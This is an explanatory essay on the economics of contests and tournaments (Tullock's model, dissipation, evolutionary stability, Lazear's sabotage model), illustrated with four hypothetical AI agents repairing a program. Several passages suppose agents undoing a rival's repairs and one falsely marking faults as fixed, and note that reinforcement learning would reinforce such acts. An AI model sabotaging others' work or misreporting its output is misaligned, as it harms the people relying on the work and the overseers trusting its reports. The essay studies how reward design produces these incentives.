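# How rewards across agents cause wasteful contests and sabotage

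## Contests, rewards and the waste they can cause

In economics, a contest is a competition in which several parties spend resources to win a prize and none of them gets the spending back, win or lose. Examples include elections, lawsuits, patent races and competitions for promotion. Economists have studied contests since the late 1960s, mostly to find out how much the parties will spend, whether anybody benefits from the spending, and when a contestant does better by harming a rival than by working harder. The same questions now come up in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers assign several AI systems to one task and have to decide how much of the result to credit to each.

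### Four ways to pay four agents

Suppose four agents have to repair a large computer program. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. The designer, who sets the rules, has 100 units of reward to hand out. By the deadline, agent A has fixed 20 faults, B 10, C 6 and D 4.

The simplest scheme is a piece rate, a fixed payment for each agent's own output, say 2 units a fault. A then earns 40 and D earns 8, and neither sum depends on what the others did. (This is true only while the budget lasts. The fiftieth repair would use up the last of it, so agents who expected to find more than fifty faults would be racing one another for the money.)

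Under a shared reward, the designer puts the same 2 units per repair into a common pot and splits it equally among the agents. Forty repairs make a pot of 80 units, and each agent gets 20.

The other two schemes pay out the whole 100 no matter how much the agents produce. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compares them. In a proportional-prize contest, each agent's share of the prize equals its share of the measured performance, so A, with half of the repairs, gets 50. In a winner-take-all contest, the best performer gets everything. There is also a lottery version, in which A's half of the repairs would give it a one-in-two chance of the full 100. A would get the same on average as in the proportional-prize contest, but three of the four agents would get nothing.

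| Agent | Faults fixed | Piece rate | Shared reward | Proportional prize | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of a joint result to credit to each agent. The last four columns show four ways to do this.

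One reason to use something other than a piece rate is that a piece rate requires the designer to know how much each agent produced, while a prize for the best requires only a ranking. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, argued that pay by rank has the advantage wherever a ranking is easier to get than a measurement. Their examples were salesmen, whose output is easy to count and who typically work for piece rates, and corporate executives, whose output is hard to observe and who compete for the top job. Faults in a program probably fall between the two. They are easy to count, but one may matter more than the other thirty-nine, and the designer may only be able to tell which repaired version runs best. A shared reward requires even less information, since the designer need only look at the joint result.

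### Contests, tournaments and equilibrium

"Contest" has a narrower meaning than "competition", as Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) point out in *Experimental Research on Contests*. In a contest, agents lose what they spend whatever the outcome. A lawsuit is a contest because the losing side still owes its lawyers, but an ordinary auction is not, because losing bidders keep their money. This spending is usually called effort, whether it consists of labour, money or time. Effort is anything an agent spends to raise its own chance of winning, whether or not anyone else benefits, so it includes both time spent repairing faults and time spent telling the designer how good those repairs are.

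By this test, the proportional prize and winner-take-all create contests, because agents spend to get a fixed sum that would otherwise go to someone else. The piece rate and the shared reward do not create contests.

A tournament is a contest in which prizes depend on the rank order of measured performance. Lazear and Rosen stress that the margin of victory does not affect the prize. A would have won the same 100 with 11 repairs as with 20. In their model, performance also depends on luck, so the agent that puts in the most effort can still lose. The prize spread is the difference between what a winner and a loser receive. It is 100 in the table, but a tournament that paid 40 to the best agent and 20 to each of the others would have a spread of only 20.

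To predict what the agents will do, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the four are equally able and each fixes one fault every two hours. Each hour of work costs an agent 1 unit, the deadline allows at most 20 hours, and agents who tie for first place split the 100. If all four work 10 hours, each gets 25 and has spent 10, which leaves 15. But any one of them could work two more hours, fix one more fault and take the whole prize, so this is not an equilibrium. If all four work 20 hours, each is left with only 5. Nobody can work longer, and anyone who works less loses the prize and ends up with zero or less. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though all four would be better off if everyone stopped at 10 hours.

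The word describes stability and nothing more. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

### Sabotage, spite and free riding

Back to the original four, with their unequal totals. Shortly before the deadline, B undoes 11 of A's repairs. A is left with 9, B still has 10, and the program has 29 repairs in place of 40. What this does for B depends entirely on the scheme:

- Under winner-take-all, B goes from 0 to 100.
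- Under the proportional prize, B now has 10 repairs out of 29, and its reward rises from 25 to about 34.
- Under the piece rate, B still earns 20.
- Under the shared reward, the pot shrinks by 22 units and B loses 5.5 of them.

These figures leave out any time B spent or risk B took in the undoing. In the two contests, B's act is sabotage, which means spending time or taking a risk to lower a rival's performance in order to improve one's own standing. Under the piece rate, the same act would be spite, which means accepting a loss in order to impose a larger one on a rival. For example, B might give up 3 units' worth of time so that A loses 22.

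The shared reward gives B no reason to interfere with A's work, but it can encourage free riding. An agent that fixes one more fault adds 2 units to the pot but gets only half a unit back, because the others share the benefit, so it may do too little.

### When spending is waste

In the equilibrium where everyone works 20 hours, the agents are worse off than at 10, but the designer isn't, because the second ten hours produced 20 more repairs for the same prize of 100. Now suppose the agents spend those hours writing to the designer about their own merits, and the best-argued letter wins. If an hour of writing is as burdensome as an hour of repair work, the equilibrium is the same, but the program is still broken. So you can't tell from the amount spent alone whether a contest is wasteful. You also have to know what the spending produced and who received it.

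The same kind of contest can be good in a sales team and bad in lobbying. A bonus for the best seller encourages people to sell more, but when firms compete for an exclusive import licence, they hire lobbyists, which doesn't make the licence worth any more. Economists call a privileged benefit like this licence a rent, and competing for it rent seeking.

The idea that such fights are a loss to society goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who compared them to theft in 1967. Hillman and Long (2017) explain the comparison in *Rent Seeking*. A theft moves money from the victim to the thief and leaves total income unchanged. But by then many would-be thieves have put time and tools into planning thefts instead of something productive. The loss therefore comes before anyone knows which thief will succeed, and the same is true of lobbying for the licence.

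A contest designer's interests can also differ from society's. In *Contest effort*, Mealem and Nitzan distinguish research on rent seeking, which aims to minimize effort because it is unproductive, from research on contest design, which may aim to increase effort because the designer receives it. Their example is an official who collects bribes from the contestants. A bribe is a transfer, so it need not destroy anything, but it makes the official's post worth competing for, and that competition can use up real resources.

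Most real cases probably lie between the sales team and the bribe. Lobbying is the standard example of waste, but Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, notes that several economists have disputed this, arguing that lobbyists give decision-makers useful information. Grant applications are also mixed, because part of the work on a proposal is research worth doing anyway. The model in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) includes a parameter for the share of their effort that scientists recoup because the work is valuable in itself. For the four agents, the corresponding figure would be the fraction of their hours that improves the program.

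### Three kinds of loss

A contest can therefore lose value through effort that produces nothing anybody wants. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, describes two more ways a contest can lose value, both through sabotage.

One kind of waste is destroyed output, such as the 11 repairs that B undoes. B's time is also wasted, but that counts as unproductive effort, as does any time A spends guarding its files. Chowdhury and Gürtler include such defensive effort in the waste caused by sabotage, and say researchers have not examined it thoroughly.

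The other loss is useful effort that agents withhold because they expect sabotage. If A knows that a visible lead will make it a target, it may fix fewer faults or stay out of the contest, in which case the designer would lose its best worker. This loss is the hardest to measure. Repairs that were undone show up in the program's change history, but repairs that A never attempted do not, so one can only estimate them by comparing A with an agent that faced no threat of sabotage.

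An exception is when the effort is worthless, because discouraging it is then a gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of an employee who keeps pressing the boss for a promotion until colleagues begin to undermine him. If he gives up, the firm loses nothing of value and he has time to work. They also count exposing a politician's lies as useful sabotage, though this stretches the word well beyond its everyday meaning.

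### What sabotage is not

Chowdhury and Gürtler define sabotage as deliberately damaging a rival for the material benefit of a better chance of winning. Other acts look much like sabotage from the outside.

Punishment usually lacks that benefit. If B removes A's repairs because A broke a rule the four had agreed on, B is enforcing a norm or acting on a sense of fairness, often with nothing to gain. Punishment is harder to distinguish from sabotage when a powerful party writes the norm. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of the Burmese junta, which presented the house arrest of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi as punishment, though it was removing a political rival.

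Nastiness also brings no benefit to the person who does it, and no norm motivates it. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the Joy-of-Destruction game, which experimenters use to study nastiness. Two anonymous players each receive money, and each can destroy some of the other's without gaining anything. In many versions the destroyer pays to do this, though nearly always less than the victim loses, which makes it spite in the sense above. The game deliberately offers no prize, so players cannot be destroying money to win one.

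Cheating is the hardest case to classify. A cheat typically falsifies its own performance, as when an athlete takes drugs or when C marks faults as fixed without having touched them. This is not sabotage, because it doesn't damage a rival's work. But an illegal act that does damage a rival is both cheating and sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention, for example, the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston had a substance on his gloves that irritated Muhammad Ali's eyes.

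Not all definitions of sabotage depend on motive. The economist Edward Lazear, whose 1989 paper Amegashie treats as the founding work on the subject, defined it as any costly action by one worker that harms another's output. Whether the definition includes motive matters for software, where intent is hard to establish. An AI system that overwrites a colleague's file might be sabotaging it or making a mistake. Chowdhury and Gürtler's criterion suggests a way to check, which is to change the reward scheme and keep everything else the same. If the overwriting occurs under winner-take-all but stops under a piece rate, it looks like sabotage. If it continues, carelessness is the more likely explanation.

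### Reward as a training signal

For people, a reward is usually money. For an AI system, it is often a score that developers use in a training method called reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely next time. The online essay *Models don't get reward* points out that the system never sees the reward during an attempt, and that the reward only changes how the system will act later. Readers of the essay objected that this is too simple for some methods, including a few that feed the reward to the system as an input. Still, the basic process does not require the system to want reward. If undoing A's repairs has raised B's score, training makes B more likely to do it again.

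Unlike money, a score of this kind is not something an AI system can save or spend. The designer also has no budget to divide, so all four agents can score 100. In training, then, A's gain is B's loss only if the designer has chosen to score them against each other. An extra hour of work does not lower the system's score unless the scoring rule deducts something for it, although B still repairs nothing during an hour it spends undoing repairs. Scarcity returns once the agents are deployed, because computing time costs money and a customer who needs one repaired program will take only one of the four versions.

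## Theory of contests: how much of a prize competitors spend

Suppose the customer will pay 100 for one of the four repaired programs, and each agent can spend as much as it likes trying to get its program picked. In 1980 Gordon Tullock published a model that predicts how much the agents will spend, and most later contest theory builds on it. Economists usually use the model to find the dissipation rate, which is total spending by all contestants divided by the value of the prize. At a rate of 0.75, the agents together spend 75 to win 100. A rate above 1 is called over-dissipation, and it means the contestants as a group would have been better off without the prize.

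### Tullock's model

There are n agents and one prize, worth V to each of them. They choose their spending at the same time, and agent i, which spends xᵢ, wins with probability

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

If nobody spends anything, all agents have the same chance of winning. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly higher spending raises the chance of winning. At r = 0, spending makes no difference. At r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of spending buys one ticket, so an agent that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. At r = 2, that agent wins four times in five, and at r = 5, it wins about 97% of the time.

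In *The theory of contests*, Corchón reports a 1996 proof by Skaperdas that Tullock's formula is the only one to satisfy six conditions. Most of them are hard to object to, such as that spending more must help an agent and hurt its rivals, and that the chances must not depend on whether spending is counted in dollars or cents. The doubtful condition is that when one contestant withdraws, the relative chances of the others stay the same. Corchón gives the counterexample of a three-team league. The first team always outscores the second in their own matches but wins the league only half the time, because the results against the third team decide it. If the third team withdraws, the first is certain to win. A judge who compares programs in pairs could produce the same pattern, and Tullock's formula would then be only an approximation.

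When r = 1, the formula describes the lottery version of the proportional-prize contest, so its predictions also apply when the prize is divided proportionally, as long as agents care only about their average gain.

### Deriving the equilibrium

The Nash equilibrium takes four steps.

1. Take one agent that spends x. Raise each rival's spending to the power r and call the sum S. The agent's average payoff is V·xʳ/(xʳ + S) − x.
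2. At the agent's best choice, one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected prize. In calculus terms, V·r·xʳ⁻¹·S/(xʳ + S)² = 1.
3. The agents are identical, so look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount. Then S = (n − 1)xʳ, and the condition shrinks to V·r·(n − 1)/(n²·x) = 1.
4. Solving for x gives spending of r(n − 1)V/n² for each agent. The total is n times that, or r(n − 1)V/n, and dividing by V gives a dissipation rate of r(n − 1)/n.

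For a prize of 100 and r = 1, the results are:

| Number of agents | Each spends | Total spending | Average net gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each agent spends less as more agents compete, but their total spending rises towards the value of the prize. Total spending is also proportional to r, so if the customer chose more erratically and r fell to 0.5, the four agents would spend 37.5 in total.

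The formula holds only while agents do not lose money by following it. An agent's average net gain is V/n minus its spending, which turns negative when r exceeds n/(n − 1). This limit is 2 for two agents, 4/3 for four and 10/9 for ten. At the limit, the dissipation rate is 1.

The number of contestants in the table is fixed. Corchón also considers agents who could work elsewhere and enter the contest only if it pays at least as well. Suppose r = 1 and outside work pays 1. Ten agents then enter, each with a net gain of 1. Together they spend 90 and give up 10 in outside earnings, so the contest uses up the entire prize of 100. If outside work paid 4, only five would enter, but they would spend 80 and give up 20, which again totals 100.

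Contestants can lose just as much when their effort is useful. In Corchón's version of the model, spending can raise the value of the prize. If each unit spent adds half a unit to the prize and r = 1, an agent gets back on average half of what it spends, so it spends twice as much as it would for a fixed prize. The four agents now spend 150 and add 75 to the prize, which leaves them 75 worse off than if they had shared the original prize without competing. They spend more because they collect the added value. If the designer collected it instead, the agents would ignore it and spend 75 as before, and the designer's gain would offset part of that sum.

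### When the biggest spender wins

With two agents and r = 3, the formula gives spending of 75 each, or 150 in total. For some years, economists took results like this as evidence that competitors could together spend more than the prize was worth. Tullock later wrote that the result had astonished him, and that the *Journal of Political Economy* had rejected his paper on the ground that it could not possibly be true of a competitive market.

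The journal's objection was reasonable. An agent that spends 75 for an even chance at 100 loses 25 on average, so it would do better to stay out. But if it stays out, its rival needs to spend only a token amount, and the agent could then profit by competing again. So no fixed pair of equal amounts is an equilibrium. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) solved the problem with mixed strategies, in which each agent picks its spending at random, with probabilities chosen so that its rival can't do better by changing strategy. For example, when the prize is 3 units and agents must spend whole units, each spends nothing with probability 1/7, 1 unit with probability 3/7 and 2 units with probability 3/7. Together they spend about 86% of the prize on average.

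Baye and colleagues also proved that no equilibrium of the two-player game involves over-dissipation on average. The proof is short. An agent can always spend nothing, so in equilibrium its average gain cannot be negative. Somebody always receives the prize, so the two agents' average gains add up to the prize minus their average total spending. Since neither gain is negative, average spending cannot exceed the prize. If agents can spend any amount and not only whole units, spending for r above 2 equals the prize exactly. (In an experiment with r = 3, human subjects spent 84% of it, when the mistaken formula had predicted 150%.)

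As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender is certain to win and everyone loses what they spend, win or lose. The winner-take-all repair contest was an all-pay auction, and all four agents could settle on the same number of hours only because of the 20-hour limit.

In the equilibrium of a two-player all-pay auction for a prize worth 100, each agent picks its spending at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If the rival does this, an agent that spends 30 wins 30% of the time, so it gets back 30 on average and breaks even. The same is true of any other amount in the range, so the agent can do no better than picking at random too. Each agent spends 50 on average, so their average combined spending equals the whole prize.

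Total spending can vary widely around its average. In contests for a prize of 100, the two contestants might spend 70 and 60 in one and 10 and 25 in the next. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated that total spending in an all-pay auction exceeds the prize with probability 0.50 when there are two contestants, and that this probability falls to 0.44 as the number of contestants grows without limit. A single contest in which they spend 130 in total is therefore no evidence that anybody miscalculated. Showing that would require the average over many contests.

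The ceiling on average spending depends on agents judging their chances correctly. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) find that contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth (over-dissipation). More confidence raises spending when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players and lowers it when overconfidence is high, perhaps because a very confident agent thinks it can win with little effort. In either case, it draws more entrants.

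### What lowers the waste

Spending falls if each further unit of effort costs more than the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) shows that in a contest with r = 1, where effort x costs x to the power γ and γ is at least 1, the dissipation rate is (n − 1)/(γn). This is the earlier formula with r lowered to 1/γ, because an agent that spends a given amount now gets only the γ-th root of it in effort. With γ = 2, four agents use up 37.5 of the 100 instead of 75, and the total approaches 50 as the number of agents grows.

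Making the task harder does not always reduce waste. Frankel and Kartik mainly study signalling tournaments, in which the prize goes to whoever appears ablest and effort matters only as evidence of ability. If an exam becomes harder, candidates get lower marks, but standing out from weaker candidates takes as much effort as before, so the waste is unchanged. The waste depends on the number of candidates, the number of prizes, and how much less effort abler candidates need for the same performance. Suppose four candidates compete for one prize and every level of ability is equally likely. If the effort needed for a given performance is inversely proportional to ability, they waste 75% of what they could have gained if their abilities had been known without any effort. If it is inversely proportional to the cube of ability, they waste 50%. Adding prizes also reduces the waste, while adding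 candidates increases it, up to the whole value of the prize.

Inequality between contestants has a similar effect to rising costs. If two agents again compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, but each unit of effort costs the weaker agent four times as much as the stronger one, Corchón's formulas give 16 units of effort for the stronger agent and 4 for the weaker. Each agent's effort costs 16, so the total is 32, down from 50 between equals. The stronger agent wins 80% of the time and keeps 64 on average. That is more than the 50 it could expect from a coin toss, whereas a contest between equals always leaves both worse off than a coin toss would.

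Contestants drop out if their costs are far enough above their rivals'. When two of three contestants have equal costs, the third spends nothing once its costs are at least twice theirs. Total spending is then 50% of the prize, compared with about 67% when all three have equal costs. This saves money in lobbying, but it is a problem for a designer who wants three good attempts at a repair, because only two contestants will try.

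A biased judge also reduces spending. Suppose two equally able agents face a judge who gives one agent's effort nine times the weight of the other's. By Corchón's formula, each agent spends 9, for a total of 18 instead of 50, and the favourite wins 90% of the time. Little is wasted because the judge's bias largely decides the winner in advance, but this also makes the contest a poor way to find the better program.

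### Contests with several rounds

Patent suits and presidential primaries run over many rounds, and an early win changes how hard both sides fight afterwards. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, analyse two players who fight a series of battles, with the overall winner determined by the sequence of wins.

A best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, with r = 1 in each battle, shows the main effect. The calculation starts with the third battle and works backwards. If a third battle is needed, it is an ordinary contest in which each player spends 25 and gains 25 on average after subtracting that spending. If A has won the first battle, A has 75 at stake in the second, because winning brings 100 and losing leads to a third battle worth 25 to A. B has only 25 at stake, because winning only gets B to the third battle. A therefore spends about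 14 and B about 5, and B wins the second battle only one time in four. In the first battle, before either has a lead, each spends about 16. The two players' combined spending over the whole contest averages 64.

That is more than the 50 the two would spend on a single battle, so adding rounds does not by itself reduce spending. But the discouragement effect keeps the total from rising to 100 as rounds are added. The player who is behind sees little point in fighting, so the leader can win while spending little. Deng and colleagues prove that spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize in a best-of-K contest, however large K is. The same holds for a tug-of-war, in which a player must get a set number of wins ahead, even though it can in principle go on forever.

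In all these formats, only the number of wins matters, not their order. An early win never loses its value, and a lead can grow until the other side gives up. Deng and colleagues contrast this with a contest in which the prize goes to the first player to win K battles in a row, so one loss erases the leader's run. When K is large, the player who is behind always has a reason to continue, and total spending approaches the full prize as K grows.

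From this they derive a general condition for almost full dissipation, which they call transient dominance. A player is close to defeat if it expects to gain at most a small fraction ε of the prize, say 1%, from then on. The condition is that, with a probability of at least 1 − ε (here 99%), both players, including the eventual winner, are close to defeat at some point before the contest ends.

If the condition holds, total spending exceeds 96% of the prize. Each player will almost certainly reach a point where it expects to gain no more than 1, and has at most a 1% chance of avoiding this and collecting up to 100. Its average gain is therefore at most about 2. The two players together gain at most about 4, so the rest of the prize must go into spending. Conversely, any contest that consumes more than 99% of the prize must meet the condition.

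Random resets are one way to produce transient dominance. If a tug-of-war may return to the start after any battle, any lead can be lost. By the same logic, a designer who occasionally resets the leaderboard would get more effort out of the contestants.

### Selection for relative success

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent maximizes its own payoff without regard to what the others earn. Suppose a designer runs the same four agents against each other many times, and after each round replaces the lowest earner with a copy of the highest. To survive, an agent then has to earn more than the others, which it can do by raising its own payoff or lowering theirs.

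Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, looked for an evolutionarily stable level of spending. In a finite population, a level is stable if no single agent can get ahead of the others by spending more or less.

If all n agents spend x and one of them spends a unit more, its expected prize rises by r(n − 1)V/(n²x), by step 3 of the derivation above. The agents' chances always add up to 1, so its n − 1 rivals lose the same amount in total, or rV/(n²x) each. Its lead in expected prize over any one rival therefore grows by its own gain plus that rival's loss, which is rV/(nx). The extra unit costs 1, so the incentive to spend more disappears when rV/(nx) = 1. Stable spending is rV/n per agent, or rV in total.

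With r = 1, the four agents now spend 25 each, or 100 in total, where the Nash equilibrium had 18.75 each and 75 in total. They use up the entire prize. The extra spending is a form of spite. If all four are at 18.75 and one goes up to 25, its average gain falls from 6.25 to 5.77. But each rival's gain falls from 6.25 to 4.33, so the big spender comes out ahead and the designer copies it. No agent needs to intend any harm for this to happen, or even to know that it has rivals. (An agent can also get ahead by damaging a rival's output directly, which Tullock's model leaves out.)

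Once r exceeds 1, total spending exceeds the prize in every round. At r = 1.2, each of the four agents spends 30, so together they spend 120 to win 100 and lose 5 each on average. Suppose one of them stops spending. It now earns 0 instead of losing 5, but the other three split its chance of winning and earn about 3.3 each on average. The agent that quit is now the lowest earner, so the designer replaces it with a copy of an agent that still spends 30.

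The gap between evolutionarily stable spending and Nash spending narrows as the population grows. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, note that stable spending is always n/(n − 1) times Nash spending. It is double for two agents, a third more for four, and 1% more for a hundred, because the harm to any one rival shrinks as the number of rivals grows. They add that in an infinite population, evolutionary stability leads back to a Nash equilibrium. So if a designer drew each group of four from a pool of thousands and compared earnings across the whole pool, most of the incentive for spite should disappear, since hurting three rivals barely changes an agent's standing among thousands.

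Gu and colleagues extend the result to agents who do not know how many rivals they will face. If each of the four takes part with a probability of one half and r = 1, their formulas imply that each participant spends about 20 in the Nash equilibrium and about 27 under selection. When agents also pay a fee to enter and can choose how often to enter, selection makes them enter at least as often as in the Nash equilibrium and spend more when they do. Fees and effort together can then exceed the prize for any r, even below 1.

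### Objections to the evolutionary result

Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that real contestants would behave like this. Evolutionary stability is usually explained by agents imitating whoever did best, but at r = 1.2 this means copying behaviour that loses money when they could spend nothing and break even. Sano considers this implausible because it can violate individual rationality, the requirement that nobody knowingly accepts less than they could get by staying out. He therefore models an explicit imitation rule meant to be more believable.

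The objection is a good one for firms and lobbyists, who can see their losses and leave. It seems much weaker for software agents that a designer copies or deletes according to their ranking, because they do not decide whom to imitate and may have no way to leave. Gu and colleagues say that the players in their own framework merely represent kinds of behaviour, and that what the players know makes no difference.

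Leininger, one of the economists behind the original result, has raised the separate question of what to count as the prize. Gu and colleagues cite his 2003 proof that evolutionarily stable spending is the same as Nash spending in a transfer contest, where the losers pay for the winner's prize. In a transfer contest with four agents, the winner gains 100 and each loser pays 33.3, so the difference between winning and losing is 133.3. With that difference as the prize and r = 1, the Nash formula gives spending of 25 per agent, which is exactly the evolutionary figure. Measured against this larger stake, the dissipation rate is again 75%, and it does not exceed 100% for any r up to n/(n − 1).

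This explains over-dissipation well, since an agent ranked against its rivals has more than the prize at stake. It is also the right measure when the losers do pay for the prize, as with a subsidy financed by a tax on everyone who failed to get it. But changing what the spending is compared with doesn't reduce the spending itself. If the designer puts up 100 and the agents spend 120 on letters about their own merits, they have still used up 120 units of resources.

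### Whether learning algorithms reach the equilibrium

Most learning algorithms adjust an agent's behaviour a little at a time in whatever direction would have raised its own payoff, rather than solving for an equilibrium or copying the winner. In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) ask whether such learners reach the Nash equilibrium, using Tullock's contest as one example. Their contest has two players and r = 2. For a prize of 100, each player spends 50 in equilibrium, so their combined spending equals the full value of the prize.

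They find that the equilibrium is locally stable, so two learners that start near it will move towards it. Near enough here means within a distance of about 33 if one plots the two spending levels on a graph. A pair that starts at 30 and 70 is inside this region and will converge. A pair that starts at 10 and 50 is outside, and both learners will at first cut their spending, which takes them further from the equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues had a test that would have guaranteed convergence from every starting point for some kinds of learner, and the contest fails it. But the test is sufficient and not necessary, so the failure leaves open what happens outside the region. (They also describe each player's payoff as concave, meaning that extra spending brings ever smaller returns. At r = 2 this is not true of low spending, as the 1994 calculations by Baye and colleagues show, though the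 local result does not depend on it.)

Learners are less likely to converge to equilibrium when r is so high that the only symmetric equilibrium is mixed. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that, under certain common learning rules, mixed equilibria cannot be stable and attract learners. Two learners in an all-pay auction might therefore keep raising and lowering their bids in response to each other indefinitely.

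Even so, agents that learn reasonably well cannot overspend forever. A no-regret algorithm is one whose long-run average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single choice it could have repeated throughout. It could have spent nothing every time, which never loses money. So if all the agents use no-regret algorithms, none loses money on average in the long run, and their average total spending cannot exceed the prize, by the same arithmetic as in the proof by Baye and colleagues. This holds for any r, whether or not the agents' behavior ever settles down.

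The guarantee applies only if each learner's reward is its own payoff. If the designer instead rewards each of two learners with its payoff minus its rival's, spending nothing is no longer safe, because the rival then wins the prize and the rival's gain lowers the other learner's reward. In equilibrium, each learner spends the evolutionarily stable amount, rV/n. With r = 2 and a prize of 100, each would spend 100 instead of 50, for a total of 200.

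## Theory of tournaments: why pay by rank invites sabotage

In Tullock's model, an agent decides only how much to spend on its own chances of winning. The standard tournament model also includes each agent's output, so it can show what happens when agents reduce one another's output. Lazear and Rosen first set it up without sabotage, to find out whether pay by rank can motivate people as well as pay for output does.

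### Effort when rank decides the prize

Take two agents who each repair a program. Effort e costs an agent C(e), and output is effort plus luck:

q₁ = e₁ + ε₁ and q₂ = e₂ + ε₂

The agent with the higher output gets the prize W₁ and the other gets W₂. Agent 1 wins if its lead in effort, e₁ − e₂, is larger than agent 2's advantage in luck, ε₂ − ε₁. Let g be the probability density of this difference in luck, so g(x) measures how often the difference is close to x.

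A little extra effort changes the result only when the two outputs would otherwise have been almost level. If both agents work equally hard, this happens when the difference in luck is close to zero, so extra effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of g(0) per unit. Winning brings the prize spread, W₁ − W₂. In equilibrium, each agent therefore adds effort until

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(e)

where C′(e) is the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost of one more unit. The equation contains only the spread. Adding 10 to both prizes makes agents keener to enter the tournament, but they work no harder once they are in it. A noisier comparison has a smaller g(0), so the designer needs a wider spread to get the same effort.

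Suppose the difference in luck is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2, so g(0) is 1/4. Effort e costs e²/2, so its marginal cost is e, and each unit of output is worth 1. Each agent then chooses an effort equal to one quarter of the spread. The best effort is 1, where marginal cost equals the value of another unit of output, and the designer can induce it with a spread of 4. Each agent then produces 1 on average at a cost of 0.5, leaving a surplus of 0.5 per agent.

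A piece rate of 1 per unit would lead to the same effort and surplus as the tournament. Lazear and Rosen prove that the two schemes are equally efficient whenever agents care only about their average payoff. If the prizes must add up to the agents' combined average output of 2, the winner in the example gets 3 and the loser pays 1. This is the same as each agent earning 1 for its work and putting 2 into a pot for the winner.

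Lazear and Rosen used the model to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills can't have tripled overnight. They saw the president's salary as a prize that mainly affects the people below who hope to win it.

The model works only when luck plays a large enough part. If the difference in luck ran only from −0.4 to 0.4, g(0) would be 1.25 and a spread of 0.8 would seem to be enough for an effort of 1. But an agent with an even chance of winning would expect only 0.4 more than the loser's prize, and its effort would cost 0.5, so it would do better to make no effort and lose. Equal efforts of 1 are therefore not an equilibrium, for much the same reason that equal spending is not one in a two-player Tullock contest when r is above 2.

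### Why a designer would rank agents at all

Even if a piece rate works just as well, a designer may prefer a ranking because it is easier to get than a measurement of output and cancels out anything that affects all the agents alike.

If the faults turn out to be subtler than expected and every agent fixes five fewer, a piece rate cuts everyone's pay for something they could not help, while a ranking leaves their pay unchanged. The drawback of a ranking is that an agent's pay also depends on its rival's luck. If each agent's own luck has a variance of 4 and the common shock has a variance of 9, a piece rate exposes the agent to a total variance of 13, while a comparison with one rival exposes it to 8, the sum of the two agents' individual variances. If the common shock had a variance of only 1, the piece rate would be less risky, with a total of 5 compared with 8. The difference matters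 only for agents that dislike risk, because the designer has to pay them extra to bear it.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, extended the comparison to any number of risk-averse agents and to any contract that pays an agent for its own output alone. They found that without a common shock, the best such contract always beats the best tournament. Their proof replaces a tournament with a contract that gives the agent, for each level of output, the average satisfaction that output would have brought in the tournament. The agent has the same reason to work, but its pay no longer depends on its rivals' luck, so the designer can keep it equally satisfied for less money.

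The tournament is the better scheme if the common shock is large enough or, for any given common shock, if there are enough agents. In a large group, an agent's rank measures almost exactly how well it did after allowing for the shock, so a designer who cannot observe the shock can do as well as one who can.

Comparing each agent's output with the group's mean can also remove a common shock. Green and Stokey cite a 1982 result by the economist Bengt Holmström, who showed that the mean can contain all the available information about the shock. In that case, an optimal contract needs only an agent's own output and the mean. Such a contract could use the size of an agent's lead, which a ranking ignores.

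Paying agents for output above the group's mean, instead of by rank, would still reward sabotage. If four agents each earn 1 for every unit they produce above the mean, an agent that produces one more unit earns 0.75 more, because its own work also raises the mean. An agent earns 0.25 more if it destroys a unit of a rival's output, because that lowers the mean.

### One term for effort and sabotage

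Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, asked what pay by comparison does to cooperation at work. His argument needs only a small change to the model. Let s₁ be the output that agent 1 destroys in agent 2's program, and s₂ the output that agent 2 destroys in agent 1's:

q₁ = e₁ − s₂ + ε₁ and q₂ = e₂ − s₁ + ε₂

Agent 1 now wins if (e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) is larger than ε₂ − ε₁. Its effort and its sabotage enter as a sum, because producing one more unit and destroying one of the rival's have the same effect on the ranking. Both are worth the spread times g(0), so in an equilibrium where agents do some of each,

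(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage

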